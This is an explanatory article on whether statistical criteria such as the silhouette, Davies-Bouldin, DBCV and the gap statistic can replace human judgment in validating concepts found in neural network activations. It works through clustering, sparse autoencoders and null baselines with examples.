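# Can Statistical Criteria Replace Human Judgment in Validating Concepts Found in Neural Networks?

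## What it means to validate a concept found in a neural network

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing it through a series of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what those numbers represent. Researchers often look for concepts, which are patterns in the numbers that correspond to something a person could name, such as French text or a dog's head. Algorithms can now propose thousands or millions of these patterns without human guidance, but someone still has to check which ones really correspond to concepts. The traditional method is to have people look at examples of each pattern, which is too slow for so many. Researchers have therefore turned to statistical scores that they can compute from the numbers themselves.

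### Activations and candidate concepts

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. In a language model, it usually belongs to a single token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Many individual neurons respond to several unrelated things. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, cites one that responded to a mix of cats and cars. A popular explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts in a layer than the layer has dimensions, so the concepts share neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, consider this only a hypothesis, because mixed neurons can also arise in networks that have enough neurons for every concept. Whatever the cause, researchers now mostly look for concepts in patterns spread over many neurons.

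They have three main ways of searching: clustering, matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, put all of them into one formula. Stack the activations of many inputs into a matrix A, one row per input. Each method then looks for two matrices whose product comes close to A:

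A ≈ U Vᵀ

The matrix V holds one vector for each candidate concept. A row of U records how much of each candidate one input contains. The methods differ in the rules they place on U and V.

Clustering, usually with the K-means algorithm, has the strictest rule. Each row of U contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so every activation belongs to exactly one candidate, which is the centre of a group of similar activations. A photograph of a dog with a ball can't be in both a dog group and a ball group.

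Matrix factorisation represents an activation as a mixture of several candidate directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) picks perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. It can therefore miss a dog's head that appears in every picture of the class "dog", because a constant feature adds no variation. Non-negative matrix factorisation allows no negative numbers, so each activation is a sum of parts that cannot cancel each other. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) applies a looser version to language models, in which only the amount of each part must be non-negative.

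Fel and colleagues compared K-means, PCA and non-negative factorisation on image classifiers, using scores that don't require anyone to look at the images. The ranking depended on the score. PCA rebuilt the activations most accurately, with a relative error of 0.54 on one network against 0.66 for K-means. K-means found the most repeatable concepts when the data changed, and PCA found by far the least repeatable.

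### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large dictionary. The units are its latents. For an activation h, the encoder computes how strongly each latent is active, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector z has one entry per latent, and each latent has its own column in W_dec, its decoder direction. In the standard version, training makes the following loss as small as possible on average:

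L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here ‖h − ĥ‖² is the squared error of the reconstruction, and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents' strengths. The constant λ sets the weight of this second term, a penalty that pushes most of the strengths to zero. Designers usually fix the length of every decoder direction at 1. Barez and colleagues explain that otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the directions to match, without making fewer latents active.

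Suppose a made-up activation is h = (2, 1, 0), and a latent has encoder weights (0.8, 0.6, 0) and bias −0.2. The latent's strength is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 − 0.2 = 2.0. If its decoder direction is also (0.8, 0.6, 0), the decoder bias is zero, and no other latent is active, the reconstruction is (1.6, 1.2, 0). The squared error is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20, and with λ = 0.1 the penalty adds another 0.20. For the activation (0.1, 0.1, 3), the weighted sum plus bias is −0.06, so ReLU sets the latent to zero.

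Suppose that the texts on which this latent is active all contain the word "bank". The latent may represent banks in general or only the word itself. In a larger dictionary, it may split into one latent for investment banks and another for river banks (an example from Barez and colleagues), or into several that detect little more than the token. Whoever reads the texts chooses the latent's name, since nothing in the equations refers to banks.

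### Structure, meaning and use

Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the activations that is both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. This definition is demanding, and a researcher who calls a candidate concept "real" may have shown only part of what it requires. The word "real" can refer to at least three different claims.

The structural claim is that the activations contain the proposed pattern. This can mean only that the candidate concepts describe the data well or, more strongly, that they are the directions that actually generated the activations. A good description does not guarantee the stronger claim. For example, one dictionary rebuilds the activation (1, 1) from two latents, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each at strength 1. Another rebuilds it just as exactly from a single latent along the diagonal, at strength 1.41. The sparsity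 penalty favours the single latent because its total strength is 1.41 rather than 2. But if the network really added two separate quantities that often occur together, the single-latent dictionary is wrong. This is called the identifiability problem. Classical results guarantee recovery of the original directions, up to their order and scale, when those directions are close enough to perpendicular. Barez and colleagues doubt that the activations of large language models meet this condition.

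Another claim, about meaning, is that people can recognise, tell apart or name what activates the candidate. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) divide this claim into three questions: whether a latent's examples share a pattern, whether anyone can describe the pattern, and whether the description predicts new cases. They complain that researchers routinely conflate these questions. A description can also fit the examples and still be wrong. Räz, a philosopher, separates a concept's extension (the things that fall under it) from its meaning, and points out that examples supply only the extension. The network may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where a person sees a plane, and both descriptions could fit a set of airfield photographs equally well.

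The remaining claim is that the network uses the candidate, meaning that changing the candidate inside the network changes the output. Barez and colleagues break this into necessity (removing the latent removes the behaviour), sufficiency (the latent alone produces it) and specificity (the effect is limited to the concept in question). A candidate that passes may still be only part of the explanation. For example, researchers have found a direction in language models that turns refusals on and off, but other structures may also carry refusal.

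A latent can be closely associated with a concept without having much effect on the model's output. For example, a latent might be active on all French text, and so be easy to name, while the later layers take the language of the text from somewhere else. Removing the latent would change nothing. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a measured case. The language model Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Guo and colleagues ranked latents for this kind of task using a statistical importance score computed from recorded activations and outputs. Removing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability. Removing the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, although the change to the activation was only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues picked this example after their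 main analyses, so it shows that association and effect can diverge, but not how often they do.

A concept can also be interpretable when there is little learned structure to explain it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders with some parts frozen during training produce latents that look nearly as interpretable as those of fully trained ones. Structure can also be present without the model using it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) treats the recovery of a plausible decomposition and the model's use of it as separate empirical claims, which only an intervention can tell apart.

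Some researchers test the claims separately. In *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) clustered the internal signatures that eight language models produced while solving mathematics problems. They tested structure by checking that the clusters were better separated than random groups of the same sizes. To test meaning, they had two language models, rather than human raters, judge whether the solutions in a cluster shared a way of reasoning. The judges found a shared way of reasoning in 77–82% of real clusters and 6–11% of control groups. When the researchers asked the models to solve the same problem by a different approach, the cluster usually changed in seven of eight conditions, while rewording the problem mostly left it unchanged. This is good evidence that the clusters follow the approach, but weaker evidence that the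 models use the concepts the clusters represent, because the researchers changed only the prompt, not the activations.

### What a criterion takes in

Validation criteria are easiest to compare by the data they require, because a criterion cannot distinguish between two cases when it receives the same data for both.

| What the criterion takes in | Example | Internal statistical criterion? |
|---|---|---|
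| Activations alone, with the candidates found in them | The silhouette, which compares distances within and between clusters; reconstruction error; stability across repeated training | Yes |
| Activations plus gradients or interventions | The change in output after removing a latent | No: it tests the model's response |
| An outside embedding model | How similar another network finds the texts that activate a latent | No |
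| A language-model judge | How well a written description lets the judge predict where a latent is active | No |
| Human raters | Whether people can name the pattern or spot an example that does not belong | No |

Only the criteria in the top row are strictly internal and statistical. "Label-free" is a wider term that covers any score that needs no human labels or ratings of the concepts under test, so a language-model judge can qualify. But such a judge has learned from human writing and has its own biases. Jedryszek and Crook studied Boltz-1, a model that predicts the shapes of biological molecules, and found that their judge was heavily biased towards latents that respond to a single amino acid. An outside embedding model has a similar weakness, because its measure of similarity depends on its own training.

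Some scores span more than one row. Goudarzi and colleagues used the silhouette, a standard internal score, but their signatures included gradients, which measure how much the loss changes when the model's parameters change slightly. The importance score in the Turkish example used the model's outputs as well as its activations, but only observed them. Guo and colleagues prove that this kind of observation has a limit. Two networks can respond identically to every activation that ordinary text produces, but differently when an activation is pushed in a direction that ordinary text never takes it. Every score computed from the recorded data is then the same for both networks, even though the push affects them differently. Determining the push's effect requires further assumptions about how the network responds, or information such as its gradients.

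Internal criteria are less common in current practice than their convenience might suggest. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audits six quality metrics from SAEBench, the standard test suite for sparse autoencoders, and none of them works from activations alone. Several rely on texts labeled with attributes such as language or profession, some remove latents and measure the effect, and one uses a language model to write and test descriptions. SAEBench also reports reconstruction error, which is internal.

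### Why researchers want a replacement for human judgment

The most obvious reason to look for an alternative to human judgment is the size of the dictionaries. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) worked with 16,384 latents for one layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. At a minute per latent, one person would need about 273 hours to inspect them. They trained 96 such dictionaries, with more than 1.5 million latents in all. Dictionaries for larger models have 65,000 latents or more, and Anthropic has extracted millions from a production model. At the same rate, one person would need eight years of 40-hour weeks to inspect a million latents, and each would still have only one person's opinion. Retraining with a different seed, the number that fixes the random choices, also gives a partly different dictionary, so some of the inspection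 has to be redone.

Human judgment has other drawbacks as a standard. Barez and colleagues call human studies slow, expensive and subjective. They also note that an explanation clear to an interpretability researcher may be unclear to an expert in its subject, and vice versa.

As Chanin points out, nobody knows the true features of a language model, so nobody can check directly whether an autoencoder has found them. Researchers can build synthetic data from directions they chose and test whether an autoencoder recovers them, but for a real model they have to rely on proxies. Human ratings are one such proxy, but people can agree on a name for a latent even if the network does not use that latent.

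What a statistical score has to achieve depends on what "replace" means. The score might only decide which candidates people look at first. Jedryszek and Crook used stability this way and needed about 4.4 times fewer evaluations for each interpretable latent they found. But they recovered only a little over half of the interpretable latents, and a simple filter for amino-acid identity did better than stability. A score could also accept or reject candidates without anyone looking at them. A high score computed from activations alone would then have to be good evidence that people would find the candidate meaningful, that the model uses it, or both. Experiments can test whether any existing score provides such evidence by comparing scores with human ratings and with the results of interventions on the model.

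## Silhouette and other measures of cluster separation

Clustering puts every activation into exactly one group, so we can ask whether the members of a group are closer to one another than to the members of other groups. Statisticians have devised dozens of validity indices that measure this from the data alone. They need these indices because many clustering algorithms return however many groups the user requests, whatever the data look like. In *Silhouettes*, Rousseeuw (1987) gave this as a reason for introducing the silhouette, still one of the most widely used indices.

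### The silhouette

To compute the silhouette of a point, first take its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and call this a. Then take its average distance to the members of each other cluster, and call the smallest of these averages b. The silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A point's silhouette score lies between −1 and 1. A value near 1 means the point is much closer to its own cluster than to any other. A value near 0 means it lies between two clusters, and a negative value means it is closer to another cluster than to its own. A point alone in its cluster gets 0 by convention. The score of a clustering is the mean over all its points.

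Suppose the points 0, 1, 4 and 5 on a line are split into the clusters {0, 1} and {4, 5}. For the point 0, a = 1 and b = (4 + 5)/2 = 4.5, so s = 3.5/4.5 = 0.78. For the point 1, a = 1 and b = (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5, so s = 2.5/3.5 = 0.71. By symmetry, 5 and 4 have the same scores as 0 and 1, so the mean is about 0.75. If the clusters are instead {0, 4} and {1, 5}, which both span the gap in the middle, the mean is about −0.38.

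Rousseeuw intended the silhouette for compact, clearly separated clusters that are roughly spherical. In one of his examples, political science students rated how different twelve countries were from one another. The average silhouette was 0.28 for two clusters and 0.33 for three, which favored three. He described the two-cluster structure as relatively weak. Another example has seven identical points and one point far away. Putting the distant point in a cluster by itself gives an average of 0.88, although this only separates an outlier from the rest. Rousseeuw therefore warned against taking a high average at face value.

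### Davies-Bouldin, Calinski-Harabasz and DBCV

Two other classic indices replace the distances between pairs of points with distances to cluster centres, which are faster to compute. Gagolewski, Bartoszuk and Cena (2022), in *Are Cluster Validity Measures (In)valid?*, give formulas for both. The Davies-Bouldin index is

DB = (1/k) Σᵢ maxⱼ (sᵢ + sⱼ) / mᵢⱼ

Here k is the number of clusters, sᵢ is the average distance from the members of cluster i to its centre, and mᵢⱼ is the distance between the centres of clusters i and j. The index compares each cluster with the one it is hardest to tell apart from, and lower values mean the clusters are more distinct. For the clusters {0, 1} and {4, 5}, sᵢ is 0.5 for both and the centres are 4 apart, so the index is (0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.25.

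The Calinski-Harabasz index is a ratio of variation between clusters to variation within them:

CH = [(n − k)/(k − 1)] × B/W

B is the sum, over all n points, of the squared distance from the point's cluster centre to the centre of the whole dataset. W is the sum of the squared distances from the points to their own cluster centres. In the example, B = 16 and W = 1, so the index is 2 × 16 = 32. A higher value is better, but the index has no upper limit, so 32 means little except in comparison with another clustering of the same data. For a fixed number of clusters, maximising the index is the same as minimising W. K-means also tries to minimise W, so an analyst who uses the index to judge K-means is checking the algorithm against its own objective.

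All these scores work best for round clusters. Suppose one cluster is a ring and another is a smaller ring inside it. Points on opposite sides of the outer ring are far apart, so a is large, and the two centres coincide. The density-based clustering validation index (DBCV), from 2014, avoids this problem by measuring gaps along the shape of a cluster. It starts from a modified distance, which is larger for points in sparse regions, and links the points of each cluster into a tree of the smallest possible total length. According to the documentation of *dbcv*, a function that computes the index, the sparseness of a cluster is the longest link in the tree between its internal points, meaning points with more than one link. The separation of two clusters is the smallest modified distance between their internal points. For each cluster,

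V = (separation − sparseness) / max(separation, sparseness)

where the separation is from the nearest other cluster. DBCV is the average of V, weighted by cluster size. The formula resembles the silhouette's, and the range is again −1 to 1. A long, curved cluster can score well if it has no large gaps along its length. Chicco, Sabino and colleagues (2025), in *The DBCV index is more informative than DCSI, CDbw, and VIASCKDE indices*, recommend it over three other density-based indices for such shapes.

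### Two concepts on a square

DBCV solves the problem of cluster shape, but it shares a more basic limitation with the other indices. Suppose a network represents two independent yes/no concepts, such as whether a text is in French and whether it is about law. Each concept moves the activation one unit in its own direction, and the two directions are perpendicular, so the activations lie at the corners of a unit square. In this example, each corner has 1,000 almost identical points.

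If the points are split by language, each cluster contains two corners. Half of a point's cluster is at distance 0 and half at distance 1, so a = 0.5. In the other cluster, half the points are at distance 1 and half at distance √2 ≈ 1.41, so b ≈ 1.21. The silhouette is (1.21 − 0.5)/1.21 ≈ 0.59. Splitting by subject gives the same result. If each corner is its own cluster, a is almost 0 and b is 1, so the silhouette is almost 1.

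The other indices give the same result, as the values below show. The middle row is for a division that corresponds to neither concept, with the French legal texts and the non-French texts on other subjects in one group and the remaining texts in the other.

| Clusters | Silhouette | Davies-Bouldin (low is good) | Calinski-Harabasz | DBCV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French or not | 0.59 | 1 | 3,998 | 0 |
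| Both answers the same or different | 0.29 | Infinite | 0 | −0.29 |
| The four corners | 1 | 0 | Extremely large | 1 |

All four indices therefore rank the combinations above the concepts. The calculation is correct, because the corners are the tightest groups. But "French legal text" combines two concepts, and the best clustering has no cluster for either "French" or "law". Fixing the number of clusters at two only partly solves the problem, because the two correct splits tie and a clustering can contain only one of them.

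The gap grows with the number of concepts. With ten independent concepts of equal strength, there are 1,024 corners. Splitting by one concept scores about 0.10, while splitting by corner still scores almost 1 if each corner has several points. With 50 concepts there would be about 10¹⁵ corners, and almost every activation in a realistic sample would be alone at its corner. A point alone in its cluster has a silhouette of 0 by convention, so splitting by corner would then score poorly too, as splitting by one concept does.

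The concepts in a real network are unlikely to be perpendicular. If a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis proposes, many of their directions must overlap. The square then becomes a slanted parallelogram, but the silhouette still favours the four corners. At an angle of 60 degrees, they score almost 1, while a split by one concept scores about 0.57. Factorisation and sparse autoencoders avoid the forced choice by letting an activation contain several candidates at once. But the silhouette cannot rate such candidates directly, because a and b are defined only when every point belongs to one cluster.

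With more noise, the index can err in the opposite direction. Suppose the square is stretched so that the language direction is three times as long as the subject direction, and points at the same corner are 0.3 apart on average. Grouping the points by corner now gives a silhouette of about 0.7, but splitting them by language gives almost 0.8. An analyst who picked the highest silhouette would find the stronger concept, language, and miss the weaker one, subject.

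Some concepts also vary by degree and leave no gap between clusters. Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, found such a case in a network that decodes radio signals. When they tuned the clustering to leave few activations unassigned, nearly all of them fell into one large cluster, and DBCV was close to zero. Yet a two-dimensional map of the activations showed a continuous band ordered by signal-to-noise ratio, which every radio receiver has to deal with and conventional ones also adjust to gradually. The low DBCV correctly reflected the absence of clusters, but it did not mean that the layer represented nothing recognisable.

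### Distances in high dimensions

The square has two dimensions, while an activation in BERT, a language model from 2018, has 768. Across that many dimensions, small random differences add up to a large distance, so a real gap between clusters can be a small fraction of the total.

The silhouette can fall as the number of dimensions grows, even when the clusters remain just as distinct. For example, two round clusters might have a standard deviation of 1 along every axis and centres 10 apart. In ten dimensions, two points in the same cluster are typically about 4.4 apart and two points in different clusters about 10.9 apart, which gives a silhouette of about 0.6. In 768 dimensions, the distances are 39.2 and 40.4, and the silhouette is about 0.03. The centres are still ten standard deviations apart, so measuring the points only along the line between them would almost never confuse the clusters.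 The silhouette falls because it gives equal weight to all the axes, including the 767 that carry only noise.

The silhouette has performed poorly in experiments on data with many dimensions or overlapping clusters. *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited* (Simpson, Campello and Stojanovski, 2025) tested 26 indices on 16,177 synthetic datasets with known clusters. In one set of tests, all the candidate clusterings of a dataset had the same number of clusters, and each index was scored on how well it ranked them by closeness to the known clusters. The silhouette's average rank correlation with the true quality was 0.71 in datasets with up to 25 dimensions, 0.27 in those with more, and 0.19 when the clusters overlapped. The point-biserial, an older index, averaged 0.80 in the higher-dimensional datasets.

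Simpson and colleagues advise caution about these figures. Most of their measures of true quality compare cluster labels and ignore the positions of the points, so they can misjudge clusterings with the same number of clusters. When the team built candidates with a known order of quality, the point-biserial index did poorly. They also note that the number of dimensions is the only property they studied that is directly visible in unlabelled data, which leaves out overlap, noise and unequal cluster sizes, among others. An analyst therefore cannot easily check whether the silhouette will work on a new dataset.

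Reducing the number of dimensions first is a common remedy, but it changes the data that the index describes. Tuononen and colleagues found that their algorithm left every raw activation unclustered, probably because the activations had so many dimensions. When they first reduced the dimensions with a method called UMAP, the algorithm sometimes clustered every activation, but the results varied erratically between layers and settings.

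### Choosing the number of clusters in language models

In 2022, clustering was a common way to look for concepts in language models. That year, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues applied these methods to seven models, including BERT, in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*. They collected activations for about 25,000 different words, each in up to ten contexts, and grouped them by repeatedly merging the two most similar clusters. They then checked how many clusters matched existing linguistic categories, such as adjectives or words with a particular suffix.

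Sajjad and colleagues tried the silhouette and the elbow method to decide how many clusters to make. The elbow method plots the total squared distance between points and their cluster centres against the number of clusters. This total falls as clusters become smaller, and the analyst looks for a bend after which further splitting reduces it only slightly. They found no bend because the total kept falling, which led to large numbers of clusters with fewer than five words. The silhouette was highest at only 10 clusters. They tried values from 200 to 1,600 and chose 1,000 by hand to balance many tiny clusters against a few huge ones.

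In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) studied how models change during training for a specific task. The elbow method again produced too many clusters, and the silhouette again peaked at 10. This time they chose 600 clusters. They admitted that this might not be the best number, but found that their conclusions were much the same with 1,000.

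The two papers share several authors and a method, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to two. Neither used an independent test to show that 10 was wrong, and the activations may well have about ten broad regions. But ten clusters were too few for what the researchers wanted to study, since they could not separate even the 48 part-of-speech tags in the comparison, let alone the 1,272 categories in the most detailed grammar scheme.

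*When Does the Silhouette Score Work?* (Teng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism that may explain the low number. Splitting a cluster reduces *a*, but it also reduces *b* by creating a close neighbour. If the new clusters are only weakly separated, the fall in *b* can lower the score more than the fall in *a* raises it. In the paper's simulated networks of linked nodes, the silhouette identified the right number of groups when they were well separated and similar in size. It often gave too low a number when one group was much larger than the others, for example when it held 80% of the nodes. Categories of words also vary greatly in size and have blurred boundaries, but nobody has shown that this caused the low number in BERT.

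Very small clusters can also distort comparisons with human categories, producing scores that Sajjad and colleagues called "high but wrong". In their example, a cluster containing only "good" and "great" matches the category "adjective" perfectly. A method that produces thousands of such pairs will therefore appear to agree very well with linguists.

Researchers still use the indices despite these problems. Goudarzi and colleagues used the silhouette in their 2026 study of mathematical reasoning, and Wulff, Lanza and colleagues (2026) used it with the Davies-Bouldin and Calinski-Harabasz indices in *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models*. Wulff and colleagues studied GR00T N1.5, an NVIDIA model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. They proposed weighting the information from the model's vision and language component by how much attention the movement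 component gives it. The average silhouette rose by 62% with this weighting, and they concluded that it improves clustering.

The percentage sounds more impressive than the scores, which rose from 0.08 to 0.14. Both are well below the 0.28 that Rousseeuw considered relatively weak, and even data without any clusters can have a positive silhouette. Part of the gain may also come simply from having fewer isolated points. Without weighting, the algorithm divided 24,000 activations into about 15,700 clusters on average, so at least 7,400 activations must have been alone in their clusters, each with a silhouette of 0. With weighting, there were about 3,800 clusters. The two scores also describe different data, because the weighted vectors come from a different component of the model. The Calinski-Harabasz index, by contrast, fell from 402 to 56. Wulff and colleagues attribute this to the isolated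 points, which inflate the index because each coincides with its own cluster centre.

### Do the best scores match expert judgment?

Gagolewski and colleagues tested the indices more directly. They took 62 benchmark datasets that experts had already divided into clusters, and searched for the division that maximised each of 52 indices. If an index measures what experts mean by a good clustering, the division that maximises it should resemble theirs. The researchers fixed the number of clusters in advance, so an index could fail only by favouring the wrong ones. They also included the experts' division among the starting points, so whenever the search ended at a different division, that division had a higher score.

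They measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical divisions and averages 0 for unrelated ones. For the 13 datasets where experts had provided more than one valid division, the researchers counted the best match.

| What the search maximised | Mean agreement with experts | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Davies-Bouldin | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Silhouette | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Calinski-Harabasz | 0.49 | 0.48 |
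| Best index that uses only near neighbours | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Maximising some of the indices produced strange divisions. The best one according to Davies-Bouldin often had one or two huge clusters and several tiny ones. In *Normalised clustering accuracy*, Gagolewski (2022) says that some popular indices favour divisions that resemble noise, and that others would work better as outlier detectors. Rousseeuw's example of the distant point shows the same problem on a smaller scale.

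The table may not be reliable as a general ranking, for several reasons. Many of the datasets contain spirals, rings and similar shapes, which put the silhouette at a disadvantage. Gagolewski and colleagues also invented the index in the bottom row. The search may have missed the highest possible score, but even if it did, any index that rated another division above the experts' still did so.

Gagolewski and colleagues' results look less favourable to the silhouette than those of Simpson and colleagues, who found it among the six best indices for comparing clusterings with different numbers of clusters. However, Simpson and colleagues used each index to rank clusterings produced by standard algorithms, and most of those clusterings were at least sensible. Gagolewski and colleagues searched a far larger space, in which an index can score highest on a clustering that no standard algorithm would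 produce. The silhouette can therefore be useful for comparing a few reasonable candidates but still be a poor measure to optimise. A researcher who tries hundreds of layers, weightings and cluster numbers and keeps the highest score comes closer to optimising it.

### Is there a correct clustering at all?

Better indices might fix some of these failures, but there are also arguments that no method can find the right clustering from distances alone. The best known is a theorem that the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg published in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (2002). It concerns any function that takes the distances between points and returns a division into clusters. Kleinberg listed three properties that seem reasonable to require:

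- Scale invariance: multiplying all distances by the same positive number does not change the clusters.
- Richness: every possible division of the points is the output for some set of distances.
- Consistency: if distances within clusters shrink or stay the same, and distances between clusters grow or stay the same, the clusters do not change.

He proved that no function has all three. By richness, the function puts every point in its own cluster for some set of distances. No two points then share a cluster, so by consistency the output stays the same if all the distances grow. Now take any other set of distances and multiply it by a number so large that all of them exceed the original ones. The function must again put every point in its own cluster, and by scale invariance it must do the same before the multiplication. The function therefore puts every point in its own cluster for every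 set of distances, which contradicts richness.

A clustering method can satisfy any two of the properties. For example, a method that always returns a fixed number of clusters lacks richness, because it can never return a division with a different number. Researchers who set the number at 600 or 1,000 have already given up richness.

Shai Ben-David and Margareta Ackerman replied in *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008) that the conflict comes from requiring a single output. They restated the properties for scores that rate a given clustering. Consistency then means only that the score of a clustering must not fall when its clusters become tighter and farther apart. Another clustering's score may rise by more, so the best clustering can change. This is often sensible, because shrinking some distances within a cluster more than others can break it into two obvious clumps. Ben-David and Ackerman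 proved that the restated properties are compatible and gave examples of scores that have all of them.

Their reply shows that Kleinberg's theorem does not rule out validity indices, but it does not show that any particular index is right. The silhouette is scale-invariant, because multiplying all distances by the same number leaves the ratio of a to b unchanged. It is also consistent in the restated sense, since it never decreases when a shrinks or b grows. Yet it ranks the corners of the square above the two concepts. Many scores can meet the same formal requirements and disagree about which clustering is best.

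The machine-learning researchers Ulrike von Luxburg, Robert Williamson and Isabelle Guyon concluded more broadly in *Clustering: Science or Art?* (2012) that a clustering is good or bad only for a particular purpose, so researchers should evaluate it in the context of its use. Christian Hennig argued similarly in *What Are the True Clusters?* (2015) that the true clusters depend on the aims of the analysis, which researchers should therefore state. For example, *DBSCAN applied to EHRs data from patients with glioblastoma* (2026), a study of brain cancer, considered only divisions into two groups because earlier medical research had found that number useful. The researchers used the index only after making this decision.

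Researchers can misuse this argument to avoid awkward questions. Zhang, Wang and Zhang (2022) cited it in a response to critics of their work on subtypes of psychiatric disorders, when they rejected a request to test their clusters for statistical significance. They argued that because there is no universal definition of a cluster, nobody can define what data without clusters would look like. But a clustering that is valid only for a purpose still has to serve that purpose. Zhang and colleagues accepted this and compared their subtypes, which they had derived from brain activity, with other evidence such as genetic risk and brain structure.

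Tuononen and colleagues likewise judged their radio clusters by a practical task, because they thought internal scores such as DBCV do not measure practical usefulness. They checked whether the clustering would leave unfamiliar signals unassigned. The original method assigned 15.6% of the unfamiliar signals to a cluster, while their improved version assigned only two signals. However, the share of familiar signals assigned to a cluster also dropped, from 92% to 79%. DBCV was near zero and could not have shown either change.

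Interpretability research usually aims to explain what a network computes. Suppose later layers of one network respond specifically to French legal texts, while those of another use language and subject separately. The four corners, one for each combination of language and subject, would describe the first network well but the second poorly. Yet both networks could have the same activations in the layer under study, so the silhouette of the corners would be almost 1 in both.

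## Comparing scores with what chance produces

The silhouette scores of 0.08 and 0.14 in Wulff and colleagues' robot study are hard to interpret without knowing what the same procedure would give on data with no clusters. That value is a null baseline, the score when the structure being tested for is absent or deliberately scrambled. Researchers can usually choose between several baselines, and the choice often determines whether a finding holds up.

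### A line without gaps

Suppose a large number of points lie evenly along a line from 0 to 1, so that they form no clusters. If K-means divides them into two clusters, it cuts the line at 0.5. The point at 0.25 is on average 0.125 from the other points in its half and 0.5 from those in the other half, so its silhouette is 0.75. A point at the cut is on average 0.25 from both halves and scores 0. The mean silhouette over the whole line is about 0.63, almost twice the 0.33 for Rousseeuw's best clustering of countries.

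If a coin toss assigns each point to a cluster instead, the two average distances are nearly equal and the mean silhouette is about 0. K-means therefore scores much higher than random partitions, but this only shows that it puts nearby points together, which it does on any data. Goudarzi and colleagues' comparison of their clusters with random groups has the same weakness, because their clusters would also have done better than random groups if the data had formed a smooth continuum.

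A stronger test is to run the same clustering algorithm on simulated data without clusters, but the result depends on how those data are distributed. Evenly spread points score 0.63, while points from a bell curve, split at the mean, score about 0.55. A real dataset that scores 0.60 would therefore exceed the bell-curve baseline but not the evenly spread one.

The number of dimensions matters even more. In 768 dimensions, the two well-separated round clusters from the earlier example scored only about 0.03, but a single round cloud cut in half scores only about 0.001 when the sample is large. A score of 0.03 can therefore be strong evidence of clusters in one dataset even though 0.63 is no evidence of them in another.

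### The gap statistic

Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, built this comparison into a method for choosing the number of clusters. Their gap statistic compares W, the within-cluster variation from the Calinski-Harabasz index, with its value in simulated reference data:

Gap(k) = E[log W*ₖ] − log Wₖ

Here W*ₖ comes from clustering a reference dataset into k groups, and E is the average over many such datasets. A large gap means that the real clusters are tighter than the reference clusters. The method picks the smallest k for which

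Gap(k) ≥ Gap(k + 1) − sₖ₊₁

where s is a margin for the randomness of the simulations.

Suppose many points evenly fill two stretches of a line, from 0 to 1 and from 4 to 5, and the reference data are evenly spread from 0 to 5. With natural logarithms, the gap is −0.67 for one cluster, 1.83 for two and 1.49 for three, so the method picks two. For the unbroken line, the data match the reference, so every gap is about zero and the method picks one cluster. The silhouette can't pick one cluster, because it has no value for a single cluster. On the unbroken line, it is highest for two.

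The choice of reference still matters. R Documentation's *Gap Statistic for Estimating the Number of Clusters* describes two options in a widely used implementation. Both spread points evenly through a box, but one box follows the original axes and the other, the default, follows the directions in which the data vary most. If the data form a narrow diagonal band, they leave large corners of the first box empty. The real data then look tightly packed by comparison, even if the band has no gaps.

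Mohajer, Englmeier and Schmid (2011), in *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function*, tested the gap statistic in several difficult cases. With two round clusters five standard deviations apart, it found both only if the larger had less than about six times as many points as the smaller. In a simulation with 100 dimensions, the average gap kept rising as they added clusters, so no number of clusters satisfied the rule. On a classic dataset of three iris species, four slightly different versions of the statistic gave 3, 3, 2 and 7 clusters. These weaknesses are likely to matter for interpretability, because network activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions and some concepts are far rarer than others.

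### What data without clusters should look like

Most real data, with or without clusters, don't resemble an evenly filled box, so rejecting that model may tell us little about whether clusters exist. *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015) makes this point about a test of whether a population divides into clusters. If the real data score no higher than data simulated without clusters, the test provides no evidence of clusters. If they score higher, the conclusion depends on whether the simulation was as realistic as it could be without containing clusters, because beating a "straw man" model is easy and uninformative.

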